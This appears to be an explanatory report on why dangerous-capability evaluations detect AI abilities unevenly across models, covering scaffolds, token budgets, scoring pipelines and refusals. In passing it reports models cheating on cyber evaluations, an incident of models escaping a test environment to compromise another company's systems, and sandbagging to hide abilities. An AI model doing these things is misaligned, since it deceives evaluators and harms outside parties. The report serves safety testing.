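# Why some AI models reveal dangerous capabilities under evaluation more readily than others

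## What an evaluation can miss, and why this differs between models

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that produce text and can also run commands and browse the web when connected to suitable software. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and so do public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The results bear on whether a company should release a model, and with what safeguards.

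Capture-the-flag tasks in cybersecurity are a simple example. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model has to get past the defences of a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. The evaluator supplies instructions, a scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure for multi-step work) and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model passes if it submits the right string before the budget runs out. A suite contains dozens of such tasks, and the model's score is the share it passes.

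Such a test measures capability, or what a model can do, rather than propensity, or how likely it is to behave in a certain way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and their testing bodies, treats propensity evaluations as a separate type. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous. A disobedient model, on the other hand, may be too weak to do much damage. The same incident can also be evidence of both capability and propensity. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, obtaining information that helped them cheat on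 the evaluation.

In practice, evaluators cannot fully separate a model's ability from its willingness, because they observe only its behaviour. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model that could find the flag but declines to attack the system fails just as an incompetent model would.

### Why a score is a lower bound

If the model finds the flag by the intended route, it has the ability, even if it fails on later attempts. If it does not find the flag, the task may have been beyond it, but the budget may also have been too small, a tool may have malfunctioned, or the instructions may have been of a kind that this model handles badly. In any of these last three cases, the model might have found the flag under another setup.

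*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues from this asymmetry that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Its main example is two tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In the first, the model exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. A second team, Google's Project Naptime, put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The first result accurately recorded the model's performance in one setup but greatly underestimated what it could do.

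The problem persists with newer models. AISI built a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures. In its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it judges dangerous capabilities, OpenAI likewise calls any one-time elicitation result "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

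The lower bound holds only for genuine successes. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least sometimes, for example by searching the internet for solutions. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep such runs from inflating its published scores. A model may also have memorised a solution or made a lucky guess. Even a genuine success on a test task does not establish how well the model would do outside the test, as Barnett and Thiergart concede.

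To show that a model is safe, a developer may offer a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, describes how to make this argument for cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways the model might cause harm, designs test tasks to stand in for them, and argues from the results that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Every failed task then counts as evidence of inability.

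How good is that evidence? It is not worthless, and one can calculate its strength under stated assumptions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model, one worrying and one reassuring. Let q₁ be the chance that a single attempt draws out the harmful behaviour if the worrying hypothesis is true, and q₀ the chance if the reassuring one is. After n independent attempts without a result, the odds on the worrying hypothesis change by a factor of

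[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

One failed attempt divides the odds by nine when q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, but the same reduction takes roughly 4,400 failed attempts when q₁ is 0.001 and q₀ is 0.0005.

The same formula applies to capability. If a model without the ability can never pass, q₀ is zero, and a failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1 − q₁. A failure cuts those odds to a tenth of what they were if the test detects the ability nine times in ten, but only to six tenths if it does so four times in ten. So Barnett and Thiergart are right that failure is weak evidence where q₁ is low or unknown, but too pessimistic where an evaluator has good reason to think q₁ is high. An evaluator may have good reason to think so for one model but not for another.

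### Elicitation and detection probability

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and more elaborate scaffolds. Evaluators may also train the model further. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by about as much as using five to twenty times the computing power for training would, but adds that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

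METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, distinguishes two kinds of failure that can occur during elicitation. Its guidelines call a failure "spurious" if it is unrelated to the model's underlying ability and a small fix would remove it, as when a bug cuts off the task instructions before the model receives them. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR recommends that evaluators fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes, and still count real failures as failures. The distinction is useful, but METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this way.

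The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and the best performance anyone could get from the model. Nobody observes that best performance directly. In the first test of GPT-4 Turbo, the gap was at least 66 percentage points, but this became known only when someone else got a better result. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early framework for this kind of testing, calls abilities that researchers are unaware of a "capability overhang". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

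Which gap matters depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart note that to assess the risk of misuse, evaluators need to find only the abilities that human attackers could bring out, though even this is hard if the attackers are a state's intelligence service. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator discovered.

The detection probability p(i,s) is the chance that evaluation method s reveals a capability in model i, if the model has it. The method includes the prompts, tools, budget and scoring rule. The probability depends on both the model and the method. Kaur similarly points out that changing the procedure or scoring rule changes the rate of harmful output even when the model stays the same, although people tend to treat that rate as a property of the model.

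If model i can do A(i) of the tasks in a suite, and p(i,s) is the average over those tasks, then, leaving false successes aside,

expected score = A(i) × p(i,s),

and the expected elicitation gap is A(i) × (1 − p(i,s)). A score by itself cannot separate the two factors. A model that passes 32 tasks may be able to do 32 and reveal all of them, or 40 and reveal 80%, or 80 and reveal 40%.

Evaluators can measure p(i,s) directly only if they already know the model's ability. Researchers can arrange this with a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait. *The Elicitation Game*, for example, reports tests of elicitation techniques on models with hidden capabilities that a password unlocks. The true ability of an ordinary commercial model is unknown, so evaluators have to infer p(i,s) from indirect evidence.

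### Variation between runs, tasks and models

Because of chance variation between runs, a model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, even with the same setup. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this variation persists even when the evaluator turns the setting for randomness in the model's output down to zero. Repeating each task helps to account for it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave each model five runs at every task and counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs succeeded, to rule out lucky one-offs. Small differences in score also mean little, because chance can produce them. On AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference that The Decoder reported as within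 the margin of error.

A model's score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a statistical method for separating this variation from the variation between runs. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the method, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, performance was fairly consistent across runs of the same question but varied a good deal between questions. On problems about the validity of logical statements, it varied less between questions and more between runs. Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty caused by differences between questions, while adding runs reduces the uncertainty caused by differences between runs.

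Published error bars usually account for these two sources. AISI, for instance, computes the uncertainty in one of its cyber measures by resampling tasks and runs a thousand times. But if a model's score is too low because the whole method suits it badly, resampling cannot correct the score, since every resample is drawn from the same low results.

Heterogeneity is this lasting variation between models in p(i,s), the share of its ability that each model reveals under the same method. It remains however many runs and tasks the evaluator adds. Lasting differences in scores can also come from differences in ability, which the test is meant to measure.

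Models can respond differently to the same evaluation conditions. AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual on cyber tasks, with the same type of scaffold, and the newer models improved more. A small budget had therefore hidden more of what the newer models could do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that the ability to exploit a large budget appears to be "model-dependent", but cautions that the samples were too small for precise success rates and that it is hard to measure the contributions of model and scaffold separately.

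A standard procedure does not solve this problem, because the same s need not give the same p. The International Network says evaluators should always score outputs by common criteria, but it leaves open how far they should standardise prompts and settings, since a model's poor results with one prompt are little evidence of what it could do with a better one. It is also unclear whether the problem will ease over time. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that future models might need less elaborate scaffolding and so be easier to elicit, though they called the prediction very uncertain. AISI's later results point the other way, at least for token budgets, because a fixed budget understates the capabilities of newer models by more than those of older ones.

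### Two models with the same ability

In a hypothetical case, models A and B can each do 80 of the 100 tasks in a cyber suite, but the evaluator's method detects 90% of A's ability and only 40% of B's. The evaluator, who sees only the scores, assumes that the method detects 90% of any model's ability and so underestimates B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can do | 80 | 80 |
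| Detection probability, p(i,s) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expected score | 72 | 32 |
| Expected elicitation gap | 8 | 48 |
| Ability as the evaluator estimates it | 80 | about 36 |

The evaluator estimates A's ability correctly but judges B to be less than half as able, although the two are equal. If any model able to do 60 of the tasks needs extra safeguards, A gets them and the evaluator clears B. The evaluator would clear B however able it was, because with a detection probability of 0.4 it would score about 40 even if it could do every task in the suite, and the evaluator would then estimate that it could do about 44.

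A significance test would strongly support the wrong ranking. If results on the 80 tasks are independent, chance typically moves A's score by about 3 points and B's by about 4, so the 40-point difference between them is nearly eight times its standard deviation.

A safety margin helps only if it is wide enough for the model whose abilities the test misses most. METR (2024) suggested adding such a margin to allow for abilities that people might unlock after the test. A margin of 10 tasks would cover A's gap of 8 but not B's gap of 48.

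Whether repetition would help depends on whether B fails the same tasks every time. If B passes each of its 80 tasks on 40% of runs, independently, then after five runs it will have passed about 74 of them at least once. If it always passes the same 32 and always fails the other 48, perhaps because something in the prompt leads it to refuse, five runs yield the same 32 passes as one. Kaur's formula assumes independent attempts, so using it in the second case would make five identical failures look like strong evidence of inability.

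An evaluation can be more likely to detect a dangerous capability in one model than in another for at least four reasons. First, the test setup may suit one model better at any stage from the test question to the reported score, including the prompt, the generation settings and the extraction of an answer. Second, some models refuse harmful-looking requests more often than others, and a scoring program may record a refusal as a wrong answer. Third, models have different training histories. An ability that one model shows when asked may appear in another only after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), and developers sometimes use unlearning (training meant to remove a body of knowledge), with uncertain results. Fourth, a model may sandbag, meaning it underperforms on purpose to hide an ability, which is a particular concern if it can recognise that it is being tested.

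## Scaffolds, answer formats and token budgets that suit some models better than others

A score comes at the end of a chain of steps, and the model takes part in only one of them. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of model m on a benchmark as

score(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D)))).

D is the set of questions. P turns each question into a prompt, I produces the model's response, E extracts an answer from the response and marks it, and A combines the marks into one number. The evaluator chooses everything except the model, m. Models differ in how they lay out a response, so the same P, I and E can produce a score that reflects what one model knows but understates what another knows.

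Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on this basis, using 48,662 questions and 10 models, six general-purpose and four specialised in cybersecurity. Most of the questions test knowledge or analysis, such as rating how severe a software flaw is, rather than the ability to carry out an attack. The results are therefore better evidence of how a scoring procedure can misjudge models than of how dangerous the models are.

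### Prompts, generation settings and answer extraction

The official settings for the benchmark RedSage-Bench use a line break as the stop sequence, so a response ends as soon as the model starts a new line. This does no harm to a model that answers at once, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first. Its first line break came before any answer, and every response was empty. When the auditors let the model finish and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points. None of the other nine models had this problem.

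GPT-5.4 failed another benchmark, SecEval, because of a token limit rather than a lack of security knowledge. SecEval allows five tokens per answer, enough for a letter or two. The commercial service through which the auditors ran GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it returned an error message to every request. The scoring program searched these messages for answers and occasionally found the right letter by accident, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

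Prompts can affect models just as unevenly. The prompt for a third benchmark, CyberMetric, shows the answer format with a literal placeholder where the answer should go. Six of the ten models used the format as intended. Of the other four, two produced mostly empty responses, Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, and Primus-Merged, one of the specialised models, continued the instructions instead of answering. These four scored as much as 90.9 points below the rest, but all gave valid answers once the auditors removed the placeholder.

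Scoring can miss a model's correct answers. On RedSage-Bench, the same Primus-Merged responses scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match the correct answer exactly, and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

All of these are spurious failures in METR's sense, because a small fix removes them. However, no single way of marking multiple-choice questions suited every model. An evaluator can read the answer in the model's text or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% by the first and 59.2% by the second. An evaluator who uses only one method for both models will therefore underestimate one of them.

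An evaluator would probably investigate a score of 0.3% from a leading model, but Gemma-4's 45.7% looks like an ordinary mediocre result. Some scoring errors inflate results instead. On a task that maps software flaws to their causes, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both were correct, and the program left the other 998 out of the calculation, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting unreadable responses as wrong gave 0.2%, while a pipeline that could read the answers gave 70.9%.

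To see how much this affects comparisons, Berriche and colleagues ran all the models through a common pipeline. They kept the questions and correct answers, standardised the prompts, limits and scoring rules where the benchmarks allowed, and used a language model to judge the answers. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark, out of 10 models tested. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks. On the smallest benchmark, with 100 questions, the new ranking correlated negatively with the old one (−0.47), and all four specialised models dropped.

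Every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of resamples, so chance in the selection of questions does not explain these moves. A fall in rank doesn't necessarily mean that a model's old score was too high, because a model also falls when others recover lost answers. The common pipeline's designers offer it as a diagnostic tool. It does not give the true ranking, because it depends on choices about which evaluators can reasonably differ, such as whether to give partial credit.

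### How much scaffolds matter, and for which models

For tasks with many steps, evaluators also choose which tools the model has, how it learns of errors and when a run ends. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a study with preregistered hypotheses and design, measured how these choices affect different models. The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace took 53 questions from level 1, the easiest, and 86 from level 2, and planned for each of five models to attempt every question three times in each of three scaffolds.

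The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model reasons, takes an action and reads the result. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model fills three roles, dividing up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing the work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

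The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's models in ascending order of capability. A software bug ended some of their attempts early, so the results depend on how one treats those attempts.

| Model | Level 1, interrupted attempts left out | Level 2, interrupted attempts counted as wrong | Level 2, interrupted attempts left out |
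|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus's accuracy was 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a gap of 28 points when unfinished attempts are left out. The defect mainly affected the two more structured scaffolds, where about a fifth of Opus's level 2 attempts did not finish. Counting those attempts as wrong gives a gap of 14 points but understates what the scaffolds can do. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. They may have involved harder questions, since the defect arose when the model fetched web pages. If so, the true gap is between 14 and 28 points.

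Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction at level 1, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points. But at level 2, Opus, the strongest of them, has the largest gap once interrupted attempts are excluded. This may be because Opus already answered 83% of level 1 questions correctly with ReAct, so a better scaffold could add little there but much more at level 2. A regression that let the effect of each scaffold vary by model also fitted the data much better than one that assumed the same effect for every model (p < 0.0001).

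Which scaffold suited a model depended more on the model's family than on its strength. At level 2, excluding interrupted attempts, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct by 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. For Gemini and GPT-5.5 the advantage was about 6 and 2 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini did best at level 2 with the planner-then-executor scaffold, scoring 86.0%. At level 1, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% with that scaffold and Haiku only 22.6%.

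These results put a rough limit on detection probability. If a model's successes are genuine, it can do at least as many tasks as it passed in its best scaffold. The share of its ability that a given scaffold reveals is therefore at most

p(i,s) ≤ score in scaffold s / score in the best scaffold.

For Opus in ReAct at level 2, this gives at most 56/84, or 0.67 (about 0.8 if interrupted attempts count as wrong). For GPT-5.5, which scored 82% in its best scaffold and about 76% in ReAct, it gives at most 0.93. An evaluator who used only ReAct would have missed at least a fifth, and perhaps a third or more, of what Opus could do. ReAct could have missed as much of GPT-5.5's ability, since a fourth scaffold might have raised its score.

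The size of these gaps is uncertain for three reasons. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, contrary to the registered plan. Separate planning and reviewing steps may partly replace that reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller with it on. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it lacked a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with that of the tools. This applies to Opus's 28-point gap but not to Haiku's poor result with the planner-then-executor scaffold, which had the same tools as the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Finally, chance alone would produce a gap between the best and worst of three results, so GPT-5.5's gap of 4 to 6 points may not mean that any scaffold suits it better.

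### Studies that found small effects

Some evidence supports relying on a standard scaffold. METR usually measures models with ReAct or with Triframe, a scaffold in which the model proposes several actions, compares them and carries out the best. Critics had suggested that models would do much better in their developers' own coding products. In February 2026 METR tested this by running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability.

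Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev likewise found modest differences in success between scaffolds. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between any two scaffolds, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. Each scaffold also tended to produce the same types of failure in both models, which suggests that the failures came from the scaffold and would affect most models alike.

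Scaffolds made a difference of 28 points in one study and almost none in another, partly because the researchers compared different scaffolds. METR compared two well-developed products with defaults that it had already found to suit the models. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct. Neither product beat a well-matched default, but a badly matched one could still cause large losses. METR also read transcripts in which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds, and rescored some runs where the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, a fault that would otherwise have looked like an effect of the scaffold.

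The kind of task may also matter. *Mini-SWE-Agent*, a minimal scaffold, reportedly solves about 74% of the problems in a well-known software-repair benchmark. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, hypothesizes that success rises with scaffold complexity at first and then levels off. Current models may be on the level part of that curve for ordinary coding tasks but not for GAIA's web research.

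Scaffolds can also have similar pass rates only because the token budget is generous. Vats and Golev found that some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Under a tight token limit, the less efficient scaffold would have run out first, and the pass rates would probably have differed more.

### What goes wrong between a model and a scaffold

Task type cannot be the whole explanation, because large effects were later found in terminal work too. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for five newer models in four general scaffolds on three benchmarks, as well as for Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. The table shows the share of 63 hard tasks that each of three models solved. The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line work.

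| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | 17.5% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | 11.1% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | 28.6% |

Claude leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30 in PI. If the tasks are independent, this 38-point swing is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is also the most extreme of several possible comparisons. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and did not measure how much results vary between runs.

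Models did not consistently do better in their own developers' products. Claude did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 49.2% in Claude Code, 8 points lower than in OpenHands. GPT never did best in Codex. This agrees with METR's result for the previous generation of models.

The transcripts show more specifically why the fit varies. PI, a very lean scaffold, sets no time limit on commands. If a command hangs, the model receives no message and the run waits until time is up, which happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, and it had its highest scores on two benchmarks there. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. This ended 55 runs, and 48 of them were Kimi's because it kept sending an editing command with a required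 part missing. Kimi avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, and it scored highest in that scaffold on all three benchmarks.

In one case Kimi made the same error in two scaffolds, starting an image-editing program in a way that left it waiting for input forever. In openJiuwen the command timed out after 300 seconds. Kimi then diagnosed the error, found that the edited image already existed, checked it and passed. In PI the command never returned, so Kimi got no sign of the error and no chance to recover before the run failed at the 40-minute deadline.

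The studies' results may differ because a scaffold substantially lowers a model's score only when one of the scaffold's default settings conflicts with how that model usually behaves. Effects would then be small on average but large for particular pairs of model and scaffold. Researchers who fix such conflicts before scoring, as METR did, should find smaller differences between scaffolds than researchers who leave the defaults alone, as Li and colleagues mostly did. This explanation fits the cases, but it remains a hypothesis because Li and colleagues compared whole scaffolds and did not change one setting at a time.

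The conflicts also make METR's distinction between spurious and real failures harder to apply. A missing time limit is a fault in the setup that is trivial to fix. Kimi's malformed commands are a weakness of the model, but a different set of tools makes it harmless. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve with Kimi should count these failures as spurious too, since an attacker could also choose the better scaffold.

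Some benchmarks expose such conflicts more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on some benchmarks to 0.85 on others, where 1 is perfect agreement, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions about scaffolds just by using different benchmarks. With the scaffolds used, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would improve the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1.

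### Token budgets

AISI found that, across its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which helps explain why it understates newer models' capabilities more than older models'.

AISI calculated how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For one recent model, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this limit from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were exceptions to the pattern, succeeding almost every time on the suite's longest tasks with only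 2.5 million tokens, presumably because they needed fewer tokens to finish.

The gain from a larger token budget depends heavily on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published budgets with much larger ones for six models, all in the same ReAct-style scaffold. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally continued to improve. The larger budgets added 1.3 points or less on two software engineering benchmarks, where typical budgets were already large, and almost nothing on medical questions, even though typical budgets there were small. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

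On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not show how well any of them could do. A curve that has levelled off doesn't necessarily show a model's limit either. On the simulated network attack The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, both levelled off. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 did so because it had reached the limit of its ability, at a low level, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

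How the evaluator divides the token budget also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Averaged over the models, ten short attempts did better on all five benchmarks where they tried this. The advantage was 18.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, but only 2.8 on FrontierMath. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A standard rule of ten short attempts would therefore favour older models.

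A spending limit can separate the scores of models of similar age. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models on Cybench, a benchmark of 39 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions, with up to $2.10 per attempt. They then calculated what each model would have scored if every attempt had ended at $0.80. The same calculation gave a different pattern on a defensive benchmark, in which models investigate records of past attacks.

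| Model | Cybench at $0.80 | Cybench at full budget | Gain on Cybench | Gain on defensive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points | 6.9 points |

At the lower limit, Opus 4.8's score on Cybench was about a quarter below its full-budget score, while GPT-5.5's was almost unchanged. However, GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, and a dollar limit buys fewer tokens from a more expensive model. How much a model gains from extra budget also depends on the benchmark, since GPT-5.5 gained the least on Cybench and the most on the defensive tasks.

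On Cybench, most of the models found nearly all their solutions within about 50 tool calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 calls per challenge, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still finding solutions after 800. A cap of 50 calls would have left GPT-5.5 with nearly its full score but lowered DeepSeek v4 Flash's score because it works in many small steps.

The models of autumn 2026 differ in similar ways, at least on tasks unrelated to dangerous capabilities. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit layout, gives GPT-6 Astra an average score of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, compared with 0.48 with 34.5 million for GLM-5.3. GPT-6 Astra also put more work into larger circuits, and its scores fell less as the circuits grew. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, found no benefit from setting GPT-5.6 Terra to reason more. The higher setting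 used 12% more tokens and changed the score by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7. That increase in tokens is too small to show much about what a tenfold increase would do.

Training is one likely source of these differences. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), researchers trained small open models to solve problems within a fixed number of tokens. One version of Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, scored 34.8 points higher than the original on competition mathematics when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. It had learned to write short solutions, which averaged about 5,000 tokens at the largest budget, compared with 27,000 for the original. Models trained with different limits may therefore respond very differently to the same evaluation budget.

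Counting the failed runs that used their whole token budget can be a misleading test of whether the budget was too small. In a joint exercise, testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran two unnamed models, E and F, on Cybench and an easier set of capture-the-flag tasks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Model E reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Yet doubling the limit to 5 million brought almost no further successes, and both models had made nearly all their gains from extra tokens before the first million. Model E often repeated itself. In 28.9% of its runs on the easier tasks, it made the same tool call at least three times in a row, compared with 12.4% for Model F.

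The two models also seemed to respond differently to other settings. Model E lost more when the evaluators removed the tool for running system commands, and its results worsened when they raised the temperature, which controls randomness in the output. Model F was less sensitive to temperature, but this may be because it ran with additional limits on randomness that Model E did not have. In a statistical analysis of the combined results, temperature was the only setting with a clear effect, and only for Model E, while the choice of benchmark had a far larger effect.

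Model F reached the token limit on only 19% of its failed Cybench tasks because it usually gave up long before, using a tool the evaluators had provided for that purpose. A larger token budget cannot show what a model that gives up early would have achieved by continuing. To find that out, the evaluators would have had to remove the tool or instruct the model to continue, and they did not test either.

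## Refusals counted as inability

When OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, on a set of long written questions about biology, the released version scored 0.0. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) attributes the score to the model's refusal to answer. OpenAI considered the gpt-oss models generally very capable at questions of this kind. The score reflected their training to decline harmful requests rather than a lack of knowledge.

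Most scoring programs record a refusal as a failure. If a model refuses a share R of the tasks, and those tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, then

expected score = A(i) × (1 − R) × (share of its ability the model shows when it tries).

When refusals count as failures, a model that refuses 85% of the tasks in an evaluation can pass at most 15% of them, however capable it is. Stricter refusal training lowers the score even if it leaves the capability intact, so scores overstate safety most for the models with the strictest training.

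Repeating the test does not help if capable and incapable models refuse equally often. By Kaur's formula, even a hundred refusals would then leave the odds that the model has the ability unchanged.

### Eight models on the same web-security tasks

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, measured ability and refusal separately. The researchers, from the security company Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University, gave eight models 20 tasks, five times each. Each task was to find and exploit a flaw in a very simple website built for the purpose. In one version the site was plainly a test server, and another language model judged whether the attempt had succeeded. In the other, the same site appeared under the web address of a real organisation, such as a power company or an airport, and the judge recorded whether the model refused.

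With the real-looking addresses, refusal rates ran from 3% to 100%. Jones and colleagues multiplied each model's success rate on the test servers by the share of tasks it did not refuse, and called the product utility. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a utility of 74% with 13% refusals, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 13% with 85% refusals. Dividing each score by the share not refused gives

Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.74 / (1 − 0.13) = 0.85

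Claude Opus 4.5: 0.13 / (1 − 0.85) = 0.87.

Both models could therefore exploit roughly 85% of the flaws, and refusals account for practically all of the 61-point difference. (Because the published scores are rounded, the figure for Opus could be anywhere from 83% to 90%.)

The division works neatly because utility is defined as a product. It only recovers the success rate on the test servers and does not show what Opus would have done on the tasks it refused. In an ordinary evaluation, where the score is the share of tasks passed, the same correction assumes that the refused tasks are as easy as the ones the model attempted. If models mostly refuse the most dangerous requests, the refused tasks may well be harder, in which case the corrected score is too high.

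An evaluator who does not want to make that assumption can instead calculate lower and upper limits by counting every refusal first as a failure and then as a success. The table shows these limits for the study's figures, treating utility as if it were an ordinary score.

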